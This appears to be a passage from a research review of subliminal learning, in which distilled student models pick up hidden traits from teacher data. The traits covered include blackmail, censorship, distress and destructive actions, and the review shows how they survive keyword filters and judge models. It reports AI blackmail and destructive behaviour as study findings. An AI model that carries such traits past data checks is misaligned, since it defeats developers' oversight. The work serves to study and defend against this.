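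Kim and Choi also tried judges with 8 billion parameters on eight combinations that had shown transfer. The average effect fell from 0.041 under the student's own model to −0.007 under the larger model from the same developer and 0.012 under the larger model from the other developer. None of the 16 new pairings passed the test, so describing two models as "both Llama" does not establish that they share what matters for transfer.

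### The Pythia seeds

Of the available models, the PolyPythias models come closest to isolating the effect of starting weights, because they have the same design and learn from the same text but differ in their random initial weights and the order of their training data. The experimenter who drew the calibration curves for these models took five of the seeds, steered a teacher from each towards entertainment, and trained a student from every seed on every teacher's data. If shared weights were decisive, the five pairs with matching seeds would show clearly more transfer than the other twenty.

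Same-seed pairs did not stand out in any simple way. Two of the five seeds, numbers 3 and 4, could both teach the trait and learn it, including from each other, while the rest mostly could not. All the students learned the trait best from the seed 3 teacher's data. The average same-seed advantage was largest after 4,000 training steps and then shrank. The experimenter suggests that some initial weights happen to contain the structure that the trait needs.

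This is weaker evidence against the shared-weights argument than it looks. The carrier data were again pairs of ordinary answers, so the steered teacher could favour answers with a related subject or tone, and a student could learn from that whatever its weights. The pairs the experimenter shows have no obvious link to entertainment (one is about how grass could live on the moon), but a few examples can't rule out a faint pattern across 10,000. A better test would use number sequences and several training runs for each pairing, since one run isn't enough to tell a seed that "just gets it" from a run that went well.

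### Identity passing between families

The clearest case so far of transfer across model families involves a model's identity. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell a Qwen teacher that it was Qwen, Claude, GPT, Llama or Mistral. The teacher generated restricted data unrelated to its identity, and the researchers excluded every identity name and alias. They trained Gemma students on this data and compared them with Gemma students trained on data from an unprompted Qwen.

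That reference is essential because any data from Qwen might make a Gemma student more Qwen-like. After subtracting it, the score for the assigned identity was positive in all five cases and at every dataset size. With enough data from a Qwen model that had been told it was a particular model, the Gemma student also ranked that identity first. This took 20,000 examples for "Qwen", 50,000 for "Llama" and "Mistral", and 100,000 for "GPT" and "Claude".

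Preferences for animals and plants also passed between families. These effects were weaker and noisier but still grew with the amount of data. The students in Liu and colleagues' table were trained on only 10,000 sequences each, so some cross-family null results may reflect too little data rather than a barrier between models. Identity may also be unusually easy to pass on, because the names of the major assistants appeared in all these models' pretraining data, and the models need only learn which one to use.

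### What a teacher from another family leaves open

If a trait passes between models with unrelated weights, the derivation above cannot explain it, so researchers often use cross-family pairs to rule out subliminal learning. This check is useful but imperfect, because Dong and colleagues' results suggest that something can pass through apparently unrelated data even without shared weights. A cross-family result also does not rule out ordinary routes, such as content or tone that any student could learn from.

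Kim and Choi's invented words show that such a cue can be as small as a few shared letters. The judges' bias towards strings that share letters with their animal's name appeared in every family. Among ten Qwen combinations using invented words, students shifted further when the other family's judge was better aligned with them at the start (a correlation of 0.84), and that alignment came mostly from the shared letters. With numbers, which have no letters to share, the correlation was 0.27. No individual effect was large enough to count as established transfer, but the pattern is what one would expect from a cue that works the same way in every model.

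When a trait fails to transfer between model families, it is risky to conclude that their different weights are the reason. The models may also tokenize text differently, respond differently to the same amount of training, or differ in their ability to perform the behaviour. Each cross-family student therefore needs its own control, and it helps to show that the same teacher's data can pass the trait to at least one student.

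The remaining possibility is that the student already had the trait from pretraining. Different developers train on much of the same public text, which now includes a lot of writing by and about AI models. A student from another model family can therefore have learned about its teacher from this text, even if the two share no weights.

### A trait or persona already in the student

Conmy encountered the simplest form of this problem while studying Chinese censorship. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, refuses questions about topics such as Tiananmen or repeats official claims. About 44% of the time, a judge model rated it as actively lying. The base version of the same model was the obvious student, but it already censored these topics before any distillation, so a high score afterwards would have been weak evidence that the teacher had passed on its censorship.

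He used the base version of Llama 3.2 3B instead. Before training, it denied about 1% of the documented facts in the test. It denied about 35% after training on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, from which he had removed the four items a classifier marked as sensitive. An existing habit of denial can't explain this increase. But the student may still have known the official claims from pretraining and learned from Qwen's answers to repeat them. The low baseline rate doesn't rule this out, because a model can know about a trait without displaying it.

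A model labeled "base" may already have the trait being studied. Conmy noticed that Qwen3.5-9B-Base is much more likely than other base models to call itself Qwen, probably because its developers included assistant-style text late in pretraining. Researchers should test a base model for the trait as they would a finished assistant.

Conmy's experiment on negative emotion addresses the subtler worry that the student imitates a character it learned in pretraining. The teacher, Gemma 3 27B, tends to express distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Conmy collected the teacher's answers to 20,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 training set, used a judge model to remove any with even mild negative emotion, and trained the student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, on the rest. In the test, the student was told over several turns that it was wrong, and a judge rated the most negative passage in each reply from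 0 to 10.

The Qwen students that learned from Gemma averaged 0.68, which is low and below Gemma's own score, but their worst replies included "My mind is going around the drain". Qwen students that learned from Llama 3.1 70B scored lower. Because the student model was the same, this control rules out the idea that Qwen already had the distress and that learning to chat from any teacher would bring it out. Conmy also checked whether longer replies had raised the scores by giving the judge more text in which to find negativity. Per character of output, every group of Gemma-trained students was still more negative than the Llama-trained control.

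The remaining explanation is that the student adopted Gemma's persona. Public writing has described Gemma's distress, so if Gemma's answers taught the student that it was Gemma, it might have reproduced the behavior associated with that name. To test this, Conmy removed all answers containing words such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind" and trained again. He asked the new student questions such as "Who are you?" to confirm that it no longer called itself Gemma. It showed as much negative emotion as the first student.

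This test is convincing because it includes questions about identity. Dong and colleagues show that an identity can pass through data with every name removed, so removing the names would not have been enough. The test rules out the explicit belief "I am Gemma" as the cause, but the student could still have picked up Gemma's manner from its answers and adopted the temperament that usually goes with that manner, without attaching a name to it.

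### Keeping the student and prompts, changing the teacher

Google DeepMind's comparison of answers from Gemini, Kimi, GLM and Olmo is an example of a more general method the team calls post-training diffing. The method starts with two complete training pipelines, one that produces a model with the trait (Gemini 3 Flash) and one that produces a model without it (Olmo 3). The pipelines differ in the pretrained model, the prompts and the answers. Researchers then combine parts of both pipelines to find out which part produces the trait. In the table, the student is always the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash.

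| Training data | If the trait appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo prompts, Olmo answers | Pretraining fixed the trait, or the data leave the behaviour open and the model falls back on pretraining | Pretraining does not produce the trait whatever the data |
| Olmo prompts, Gemini answers | The trait does not need Gemini's own prompts | The prompts may matter, or only Gemini's own prompts bring out the answers that teach the trait |
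| Olmo prompts, a mixture of both answers | The Gemini answers in the mixture are enough | The trait needs Gemini answers that the mixture left out |

In the first two rows, blackmail and date confusion appeared with Gemini's answers and largely disappeared with Olmo's, so pretraining had not fixed either trait, and neither depended on something peculiar to Gemini's prompts. Kimi's and GLM's answers gave results like Olmo's, so Olmo's answers are unlikely to have suppressed the traits in some unusual way.

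The finished Olmo model almost never noticed that it could blackmail anyone, so its good behaviour may show only that it was not capable enough. But the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini students, and it was the least likely to act on it after noticing. The change of teacher therefore affected how the student behaved once it noticed the opportunity, not just how well it understood the scenario.

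Four of the seven explanations remain possible after this comparison. Gemini's answers may still contain faint examples of the trait, or the trait may transfer through subliminal learning. The answers may evoke a Gemini persona that the student knows from pretraining, or the student may infer a persona from the answers themselves. Subliminal learning is less likely because the teacher and student have different starting weights, but given the transfer between Qwen and Gemma, this difference does not rule it out.

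When the team chose randomly between Gemini's and Olmo's answer for each prompt, date confusion rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share. Blackmail rose faster, so even a small share of Gemini answers had a disproportionate effect. It increased even when the team used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all of which Gemini or Olmo had refused. Many different parts of the data therefore seem able to produce blackmail, which fits a persona somewhat better than a single overlooked set of bad examples.

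### Why negative emotion behaved differently

The third trait the team studied, negative emotion, did not transfer from the teacher. The Gemini student showed less of it when trained on Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's, and with Olmo's prompts the level was about the same whichever model wrote the answers. After training on identical Olmo data, the Gemini student showed significantly more negative emotion than a student built on Olmo's own pretrained model. Part of the Gemini student's distress in this experiment therefore came from its pretrained model, though a researcher who looked only at finished models might have attributed it to the Gemini teacher.

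The likely reason is that the training data doesn't match the test. The test involves repeated rejection over many turns, while each teacher answered the Olmo prompts in a single reply. If few prompts involve frustration, the answers contain little about how to handle it, and the student falls back on its pretraining. The training data had more relevant material for blackmail and date confusion, since hundreds of the prompts led to role play or mentioned a date. Google DeepMind also leaves open the possibility that some of Gemini's own prompts provoke frustrated answers, and that those answers teach the trait.

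Conmy's result complicates the idea that the Olmo prompts cannot transmit negative emotion, because he drew on the same collection of prompts and the trait did pass from Gemma to Qwen. His teacher, Gemma, was among the most distressed models available, and his student, Qwen, came from a different family. Perhaps the prompts transmit the trait only weakly, so the effect appears only when the teacher is extreme or the student starts with little of the trait. Training the pretrained Gemini model on Gemma's answers would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

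The three traits behaved differently, which also counts against the simplest persona explanation, in which the student takes on all of Gemini's habits together. It does not rule out that the data evoke the persona only in part.

To rule out shared pretraining, researchers need a trait that pretraining could not have linked to the teacher. They could choose a student whose pretraining ended before the teacher's release, although it may still know about the teacher's predecessors. In a stronger design, researchers give one copy of a released model the trait and another copy its opposite, as Tang and Yen did with willingness to accept harm. Whatever the students learned about that model in pretraining applies equally to both copies, so it cannot explain why the copies' students differ.

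## Trait content left in the training data

Two copies of a model that differ only in a trait may still write noticeably different text. A teacher that favors Britain may mention rain and tweed more often than the copy without that trait, and a student trained on thousands of the teacher's answers could learn to favor Britain from what they say. This semantic leakage counts as transfer, but calling a result subliminal requires showing that the carrier data do not express the trait, which is much easier with some kinds of carrier data than with others.

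### Numbers, chess moves, code and prose

| Carrier | Where meaning can enter | What a fixed rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Numbers with associations, such as 13 | The reply contains only numbers, in the right format |
| Chess moves | The choice of opening | The moves are in valid notation |
| Code and shell commands | Names, comments, the choice of tool | Listed words and commands are absent |
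| Ordinary prose | Every word, the tone, the choice of subject | Listed words are absent |

Numbers carry the least trait content of the four, but they can still have meanings related to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives the example of a cat-loving teacher that writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. A Trump-loving teacher could likewise favour 45 and 47, since he was the 45th and 47th US president. A format rule would not remove any of these numbers.

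The same paper tested whether such associations carry the preference by adding random noise to a model's weights and making both teacher and student from the noisy copy. Noise should blur learned associations and weaken any transfer that depends on them, but the shift in animal preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This suggests that the preference transfers through accidental connections inside the model rather than through meaning, although noise might also make a student's preferences easier to shift.

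To test whether a smaller set of numbers would weaken transfer, Van der Weijden and colleagues restricted Qwen teachers to two-digit or one-digit numbers and kept everything else the same. Transfer became stronger as the numbers got shorter for every animal except the panda, even though a smaller set leaves less room for hidden associations. This counts against the idea that the numbers' meaning carries the trait, because it is hard to see how a teacher could express a liking for eagles with only the digits 0 to 9.

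A smaller range of numbers may concentrate the signal. Ten thousand replies of ten numbers contain about 100,000 numbers. If these are spread evenly over 1,000 possible values, each value appears about 100 times, and its frequency has a random error of about 10%. With only ten possible values, each appears about 10,000 times and the error falls to about 1%, so a student could learn a much weaker bias. The real difference is probably smaller, because Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time and predicts the same ten digit tokens in either case.

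The same researchers replaced numbers with chess moves, reasoning that a teacher writing random numbers isn't teaching anything. The teacher saw the start of a real opening and continued it by up to ten moves. Preferences still transferred, but significantly less than through numbers, and the drop was much larger for Qwen than for Gemma. The filter checked the notation but not whether the moves were legal. They often weren't, which may have added noise.

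Chess games can also contain trait content that no notation rule would catch. Some openings are named after animals in the study, such as the Elephant Gambit and the Dragon Variation of the Sicilian Defence, so a teacher that loves dragons could choose moves that lead to the Dragon. Models that rarely produce a legal sequence of moves are unlikely to be doing this, but a model that is better at chess might.

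Code gives a teacher far more ways to express a trait, because variable names, comments and example strings are all ordinary language. Even bare commands involve choices that can reflect the trait. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to fix every file-permission problem with the command chmod. The teacher then wrote commands for unrelated jobs such as checking memory use, and the researchers discarded any reply that mentioned chmod. A Qwen student trained on the remaining replies tried chmod first in 45% of permission tasks, up from 0% before training. The test had only 20 tasks, and the study's one control student for shell commands was a Llama model, so some of the rise may come simply from learning to write short commands.

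Any word in prose can carry meaning, so the best a researcher can do is hold the meaning fixed. Gisler and colleagues did this by having the teacher paraphrase text, so that it controlled the wording but not the subject. They kept only faithful paraphrases, which they checked with a second judge model and a keyword analysis. Their result is the best evidence for subliminal transfer through prose, though the teacher and student were built on the same model.

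### What each check can catch

A format rule is the only check that guarantees anything, and it guarantees only the form of the data. The other checks estimate how much trait content remains, and each can miss different kinds of it.

Keyword filters miss trait content that their writers did not anticipate. In their main experiment, Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file, even when a reversible one would work. The teacher wrote 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, and the researchers removed any plan that matched one of 25 patterns (delete, purge, wipe and so on) or named a destructive tool. On ambiguous tasks, students trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible tools, did so in 6.9%.

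The researchers then gave the filtered plans to a model judge and told it to flag any that even hinted at disposal. It flagged 1 of the 1,200 plans, which contained a call to a purge tool that the keyword rule had missed. Removing that plan did not reduce the transfer.

When a judge flags nothing in the training data, how much that result can be trusted depends on how well the judge was tested. In a trial whose examples avoided the filtered keywords, this judge caught all five destructive examples and passed all three harmless ones. But a judge that catches only 55% of such destructive examples would still catch all five about one time in twenty. The trial should use many more than five examples, and they should be as subtle as the traces the judge is supposed to find.

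Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. Conmy combined three passes of one judge model on the data that had passed negative emotion from Gemma to Qwen. A single pass had removed 1,011 of 20,000 answers. Removing every answer flagged in any of the three passes took out 1,988, but most of the extra answers were borderline cases. The student's average negativity fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on the ten-point scale, and the ranges across seeds overlapped. All three passes miss whatever that model fails to notice, so the result doesn't show whether a different kind of judge would have done better.

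Researchers can test for trait content without defining the trait by training a classifier on examples from the trait teacher and a control teacher, then checking whether it can tell new examples apart. Van der Weijden and colleagues' score of 0.53 for the panda-loving teacher's numbers means that, given one sequence from each teacher, the classifier ranks them correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

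That shows that a single sequence reveals almost nothing, but the dataset as a whole may still reveal the trait, because a student sees 10,000 sequences and small biases add up. If the 0.53 is a real difference and the classifier's scores are roughly normal, comparing the average score of 100 trait sequences with that of 100 control sequences would correctly identify the trait set 77% of the time. With 1,000 of each, it would do so 99% of the time. Whether 0.53 is a real difference depends on the size of the test set. With 6,000 sequences from each teacher, the standard error would be about 0.005, so 0.53 would be well above chance.

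Students do accumulate signals in this way. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) varied the number of lists of numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A fully fine-tuned Qwen student named the cat in 3% of answers after training on 25,800 examples, but acquired a strong preference for cats with 500,000. The earlier failures of full fine-tuning were therefore at least partly due to a shortage of data. Repeating 10,000 examples for up to 40 passes was a poor substitute for more examples, at least for students with high-rank LoRA adapters, which suggests that the signal builds up across different examples. A typical list from the larger set would look no more suspicious than one from the smaller set.

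A high classifier score does not prove leakage. Dang and colleagues' classifier perfectly separated the destructive teacher's plans from the original model's, scoring 1.00, but it relied most on format words such as "use", "function" and "tool". The teacher's plans were also much shorter, at about ten words compared with 65. Teachers without the trait wrote in the same clipped form, and those teachers' students behaved much like the untrained model in a test where agents could investigate before acting.

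Classifiers could still distinguish the teacher's data from the format-matched teacher's on shared prompts, scoring 0.85 to 0.88 from phrasing and 0.73 to 0.78 from the sequence of tools. Here, too, the difference was not an obvious display of the trait. The destructive teacher's surviving plans used the less consequential tools, so a student that copied them would have become more cautious. When a classifier shows that two datasets differ, someone still has to find out how.

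### The dispute over ordinary prose

*Subliminal Learning Across Models* reported that prose could carry a preference from one model family to another, which numbers mostly could not. A Gemma model answered everyday instructions while favouring one of five subjects: Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. Keyword rules removed most references to the subject. A judge model that was told the subject then rated each answer three times, and answers with any rating above zero were discarded. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers began to name the subject as their favourite, while students trained on clean data did not. Draganov and colleagues later named the effect phantom transfer.

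Some of the surviving answers still hint at the teacher's trait, and the post does not claim that the data were free of meaning. The teacher that favoured Catholicism chose gold when asked for a colour that describes joy, and the one that favoured the UK offered a grey tweed cloak when asked for a metaphor for winter. One commenter objected that this was subtle generalisation rather than subliminal learning, and predicted that a capable model could guess the favoured subject from the data.

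Another commenter asked Claude Opus 4.5 to identify the subject of each dataset, giving it 1,000 examples from each, without the most obvious ones, and an explanation of the experiment. It identified the UK and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. The team behind the post ran a similar test on three of the datasets without explaining subliminal learning, and the model got one right. The datasets clearly contained traces of their subjects, but not always enough for a single reader to identify them.

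Conmy raised the same doubt, citing early work by Blank and Bhatia that suggested the filters miss associations such as London with rain or with fish and chips. A keyword list for the UK is unlikely to include "rain", and a judge would be wrong to reject every answer that mentions it. But if rain, tweed, pubs and fish all appear slightly too often across 10,000 answers, the student can learn the trait from that pattern.

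Feng and colleagues tested the idea on phantom-transfer data favouring Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A newer judge model, given the original judge's instructions, rejected about half of a sample of those answers and only 2% of the others. The researchers then had the same teacher write a fresh dataset and filtered it with the newer judge. Students with a rank-1 LoRA add-on named Catholicism about half as often as before, and the gap was wider at rank 256. This is direct evidence that a better filter removes part of the effect, but it comes from one seed. Even fainter associations, or something else, could explain the half that remained.

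The traces are easier to see in the dataset as a whole than in any one answer. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and subtracted the embeddings of clean models' answers to the same prompt. They averaged the differences over the dataset and found the 20 terms closest to the average. When they had a clean version of the teacher for comparison, a term related to the hidden subject appeared among the 20 for 97% of datasets, and terms related to a wrong subject appeared 7% of the time. Without a clean teacher, the figures were 57% and 11%.

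The method identifies a dataset's topic but not its attitude towards that topic, so a dataset hostile to Catholicism might give much the same result. It still recovers the topic from answers that had passed a filter that checked each example separately. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) also reports a method for identifying the trait in phantom-transfer data without knowing it in advance.

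When a student picks up a trait similar to its teacher's, this does not show that the training data had meaning related to the trait. Students of the Stalin data often declared a love of Lenin, and students of the more heavily filtered Catholicism data preferred Eastern Orthodoxy. Vague hints in the data could produce these results, but students trained on other carriers also drift to neighbouring traits. For example, the student of a vermilion-loving teacher came to prefer red.

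Comparing model families gives stronger evidence. In the prose experiments, students from other families were about as susceptible as students built on the teacher's own model. Feng and colleagues found a large difference when they used number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. A Llama student trained on a million of these lists named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, while Qwen students trained on the same lists named it in 57% to 80%. A signal that almost any model can use probably carries information about the world, such as where it rains. Cross-family transfer through prose is therefore best treated as semantic leakage until someone shows otherwise. Gisler and colleagues' same-model paraphrases remain a plausible case of subliminal transfer.

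The dispute matters in practice because studies of data poisoning have found that filtering does not reliably remove a preference that someone planted on purpose.

### When the filter carries the signal

Filtering can also create a signal that no single example contains. Suppose a teacher with a preference for deleting things answers 60 kinds of request, and a filter removes every answer that mentions deletion. Most requests about old files and unused accounts will disappear, while most requests about reports will stay. The student will then see few examples of handling an old file without deleting it. Each remaining answer is harmless, but which answers remain depends on the teacher's trait.

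In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the keyword filter removed far more plans from the destructive teacher than from the control teachers. Across three training seeds, it kept 64, 245 and 127 of the destructive teacher's 400 plans, compared with at least 397 for the controls. The destructive teacher's remaining plans covered 22, 52 and 38 of the 60 original prompts, while the controls' plans still covered all 60. The students therefore differed from their controls in the amount of training data and the tasks it covered, as well as in which teacher generated it.

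Across ten sets of conditions, students tended to show more of the trait when the filter had kept less of the data, but the pattern was not statistically significant. It could also arise because a teacher with a stronger trait will lose more plans to the filter and may pass on more of the trait by any route. Heavy filtering is not necessary for transfer, since with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters the students became more destructive even though the filter kept most of the data.

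Researchers can remove most of this problem by dropping a prompt from every dataset if any teacher's answer to it fails the filter, then cutting all the datasets to the same size. König and colleagues similarly kept only prompts that their teacher had answered properly both with and without steering. The remaining answers are still a selected sample of what the trait teacher would have written, but the student and its control are trained on the same prompts.

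Long and Paulo showed, in an experiment without a teacher, that selection alone can transmit a trait. They trained Llama-3.2-1B to continue lists with uniformly random numbers and estimated how far each number had pushed the model towards naming the elephant rather than other animals. They then trained fresh copies on the same lists but left 27% of the numbers out of the loss.

| Numbers ignored in training | Share of answers naming the elephant |
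|---|---|
| Model before training | 17% |
| 27% chosen at random | about 20% |
| The 27% that pushed hardest against the elephant | 80% |
| The 27% that pushed hardest towards it | about 0% |

The random row is the essential control because it shows that ignoring numbers has no effect unless the choice of numbers depends on the elephant. The effect also didn't come from a few numbers with a strong influence. When Long and Paulo ignored one tenth of the ranking at a time, the elephant's share rose steadily from 1% to 50% as they moved from the most favourable tenth to the least favourable.

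This experiment shows that a dataset may not be neutral even when every item in it is, but it would be a mistake to read more into it. Long and Paulo chose the numbers using detailed knowledge of the student, and the best choice varied between models and even between training seeds. When they ranked the numbers using the original model instead of one already trained on the lists, ignoring the unfavourable ones raised the elephant rate only to between 25% and 28%. A keyword filter isn't designed to select data that favours a trait, as they did.

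### Deleting prompts or answering them again

A researcher who suspects that certain prompts carry the trait can test this by deleting those prompts, or by keeping them and having a model without the trait write the answers. The two tests can give opposite results.

Google DeepMind and Conmy tried both in the blackmail experiments described earlier, where the suspect prompts were those that led to role play. The table adds two traits. For date confusion, Google DeepMind flagged the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For censorship, Conmy flagged answers on topics sensitive in China.

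| Trait | Prompts flagged | All answers kept | Flagged prompts deleted | Flagged prompts answered by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (Gemini student) | 540 of 10,000 | Present | Almost no change | Largely gone |
| Date confusion (Gemini student) | 734 of 10,000 | Present | Almost no change | Largely gone |
| Blackmail (Nemotron student) | 844 of 20,000 | 25.8% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| Denying facts China censors (Llama student) | 4 of 20,000 | Over 30% | About 35% | Not tested |

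Google DeepMind also ran the swap in reverse, using Gemini's answers on only the flagged prompts and Olmo's answers everywhere else. This was enough to produce each trait. A small set of answers could therefore cause the behaviour, and replacing that set could remove it, but deleting the set had no effect.

These results are consistent with each other if the rest of the data also encourages the trait, but less directly. When the role-play prompts are deleted, the student has no examples of role play to learn from, so its role-play behaviour depends on what kind of assistant the other 9,460 answers imply. Good answers to the same prompts teach it a different behaviour. If the trait survives a deletion, the deleted examples were therefore not necessary for it, but they may still have been harmful, and the remaining data may not be clean.

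A fall in the trait after the answers are rewritten doesn't prove that the old answers were its source, because the new ones may actively teach the opposite. The replacement model is also a teacher. Conmy used a Qwen model that blackmailed in 2% of trials, and the student still blackmailed in 8.7%, about four times that rate.

The natural comparison is to replace the answers to the same number of prompts chosen at random. Google DeepMind's random mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's answers serve this purpose. Date confusion was roughly proportional to Gemini's share of the mixture, so replacing 734 random answers should have removed about 7% of it. Replacing the 734 answers that involved dates removed most of it, which shows that those prompts clearly mattered. The evidence is less clear for blackmail, which changed with almost every swap the team tried.

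In the censorship experiment, the filter flagged only 4 of 20,000 answers, and the habit of denial survived their removal. The habit may have passed through answers unrelated to it, or the filter's definition may have been too narrow. Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that more general political content may be responsible, and a filter for Tiananmen and the Uyghurs would not remove an evasive answer about some other government.

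Conmy then added 660 new prompts about China to the 20,000. The student's rate of denial rose to 48% when the censoring Qwen model answered them, and fell to about 5% when a more honest Gemma model did. For a developer who wants an honest model, adding the Gemma answers is an easy and effective repair. But the new prompts covered the subject of the test, so the honest answers probably taught the student directly what to say about it. It is still unknown how the original 20,000 answers passed on the denial.

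## Measuring the trait in the student

A student can appear to have picked up a trait on one measure and not on another. The table lists the main measures, ordered roughly from the most sensitive to those closest to what a user would notice.

| Measure | What the researcher records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internal readout | Change in the student's weights or activations in a direction linked to the trait | The change may never affect an answer |
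| Probability of the trait answer | How likely the student finds "owl" after a fixed question | The student may not answer in that form |
| Forced choice | Which of two offered options the student favours | The order of the options can decide the result |
| Sampled answers | Share of written answers that name the owl | Sampling settings can hide a less likely answer |
| Unprompted mentions | Share of stories or everyday answers that include an owl | A mention may not be a preference |

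### Internal readouts

The word ranking in which "disgusting" came first for students of hating teachers came from a method that Amjith and colleagues call a weight lens. It scores each candidate word w by

s(w) = Σₘ ‖τᵀΔWₘ‖²,

where τ is the direction that represents the word inside the original model and ΔWₘ is the change in the m-th of the weight matrices that write to the model's internal state. Among 30 possible answers, the lens ranked the true trait first for 25 of 30 students. Ranking the same answers by how much their log-probability had risen did so for at most 17.

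An internal readout needs a control student, just as a count of answers does. The lens ranks some word first for every student, even one with no trait, so Amjith and colleagues compared each word's score with its scores in ten neutral students. With that comparison, the lens separated 54 trait students from the neutral ones almost perfectly.

### From probability to sampled answers

The probability of the trait answer is closer to behaviour and still requires no sampling. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it at fixed points during training as

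P(trait) = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ P(v | pᵢ),

where the pᵢ are N = 50 questions about favourite animals and v runs over the ways of writing the name, such as "dragon" and "Dragon", with and without a leading space. A model may treat these as different tokens, so scoring only one of them could miss the change.

Feng and colleagues instead ask the student a question, begin its reply with words like "My favorite animal is the", and record the probability that the next token is the animal's name. They note that this probability changes before the share of sampled answers naming the animal does. In one run with full fine-tuning on 500,000 examples from a cat-loving teacher, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, while the share of sampled answers naming it stayed near zero for about a thousand updates and then climbed abruptly.

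The delay probably comes from nucleus sampling, which discards unlikely tokens before choosing one. By default, Qwen2.5-7B keeps tokens in order of likelihood until their probabilities total at least 80%. Suppose the student gives "dog" 60%, "panda" 22% and "cat" 14%. Dog and panda total 82%, so the student never answers "cat". If further training changes the figures to 58%, 20% and 18%, dog and panda total only 78%, so the sampler also keeps "cat". The share of "cat" answers then jumps from zero to about 19%, although the token's probability rose by only 4 points. A researcher can check for this by disabling the cutoff or by reporting the probability next to the sampled rate.

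The student's token probabilities can also change without changing what it writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote to multiple-choice questions with the probabilities they gave to the first token. The two often disagreed, and the paper warns against relying on first-token scores where refusals are likely. Its models are now old, but Kim and Choi found a related gap in newer ones.

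Kim and Choi found transfer in 17 combinations, and they also count an eighteenth that met a slightly looser threshold. All 18 results rest on the preference margin, which compares the probabilities of two animal names inside fixed sentences. They sampled written answers in only twelve combinations, seven of them among the 18. The student's choice of animal moved towards the judge's in two of the twelve, one of which was not among the 18, and neither result was significant after correction for the number of tests. The limited sampling makes the contrast between the two measures a little less stark.

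The effects were also small. The choice moved in two experiments, one of which was the Llama experiment with warblers, slugs and number lists. There, the odds of "warbler" against "slug" differed by about 6% between the paired students. If the two names start out equally likely, that changes the warbler's share of answers by only about 1.5 percentage points.

The matching experiment with sloths and lemurs showed twice as much transfer on the margin but no change in the chosen animal, so the size of the transfer does not fully explain the result. Kim and Choi traced the difference to the form of the name. A direct answer usually begins with a capitalised singular, such as "Warbler", and the shift reached that form for warblers and slugs but not for sloths and lemurs. Researchers who measure probability should therefore score the forms that the student uses in its answers.

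In forced choice, models often favour an option because of its position. Kim and Choi found that the result often reversed when they swapped the order of the two animals, so they did not use forced choice for individual pairs of students. In later experiments with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, they used it only at points in training where both orders gave the same result.

Different measures of the same trait could contradict each other. In one case, a judge that favored rudeness scored number lists for a Qwen student. This student was paired with another whose judge favored politeness. The preference margin moved significantly away from rudeness, while the forced-choice and open-question scores moved significantly towards it. All three were calculated from the probabilities of prepared answers, so none of them shows that the student wrote ruder text.

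Unprompted mentions sometimes reveal a trait that direct questions miss. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. They recommend measuring both direct answers and unprompted mentions, using prompts such as "Tell me a short story" for the latter. But students of cat-hating teachers also bring up cats, so a story about a cat is better evidence of an association with cats than of a liking for them.

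### Ten generations of students

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, compared behaviour with an internal readout as a trait passed down a chain of models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it write number lists. They removed any output that was not a number list and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That student then wrote the number lists for the next student, and they repeated this for ten generations in three separate chains.

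Every model answered 20 questions that required choosing an animal, three times each. The measure was the share of answers that mentioned an owl. This was 100% for the three teachers, 55.6% for the first generation of students and 21.1% for the tenth. None of 300 answers from the original model mentioned an owl.

The internal readout was an activation probe, which measures how far a model's activations have moved from the original model's in a chosen direction:

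π = v·[h(student) − h(original)],

where h is the activation at the last token of the question. The direction v is the average movement of the teachers in the other two chains, so it owes nothing to the chain under test. By the tenth generation, the probe still gave 57.5% of the teacher's reading at the layer that Vo and colleagues mainly used.

The gap between the keyword count and the probe was widest when the questions were asked without Qwen's default system prompt. The tenth-generation students then mentioned an owl in none of 180 answers, but the probe was positive on all 20 questions in every chain. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of answers without the prompt, so the keyword count was working. A control chain that started from a model with no owl training gave probe readings close to zero.

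A chain that produces no owls in response to 20 questions might still produce them in response to others. The 95% interval for the share of such questions that produce an owl extends up to 16%. The three answers to each question are not independent, so the number of questions matters more than the number of answers.

A positive probe reading does not prove an owl preference either. Vo and colleagues also built a decoy direction from the difference between two sets of dolphin prompts, and the students' readings on it were about as high as on a direction that contrasted owls with dolphins. In a more convincing test, they added a tenth-generation student's overall change in activation to the original model while it wrote. At the strongest reported setting, the original model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers without the system prompt. The same procedure with a student from the control chain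 produced no mentions of owls. The tenth-generation students had therefore acquired a change that could make the original model mention owls, though they did not mention owls themselves without the system prompt.

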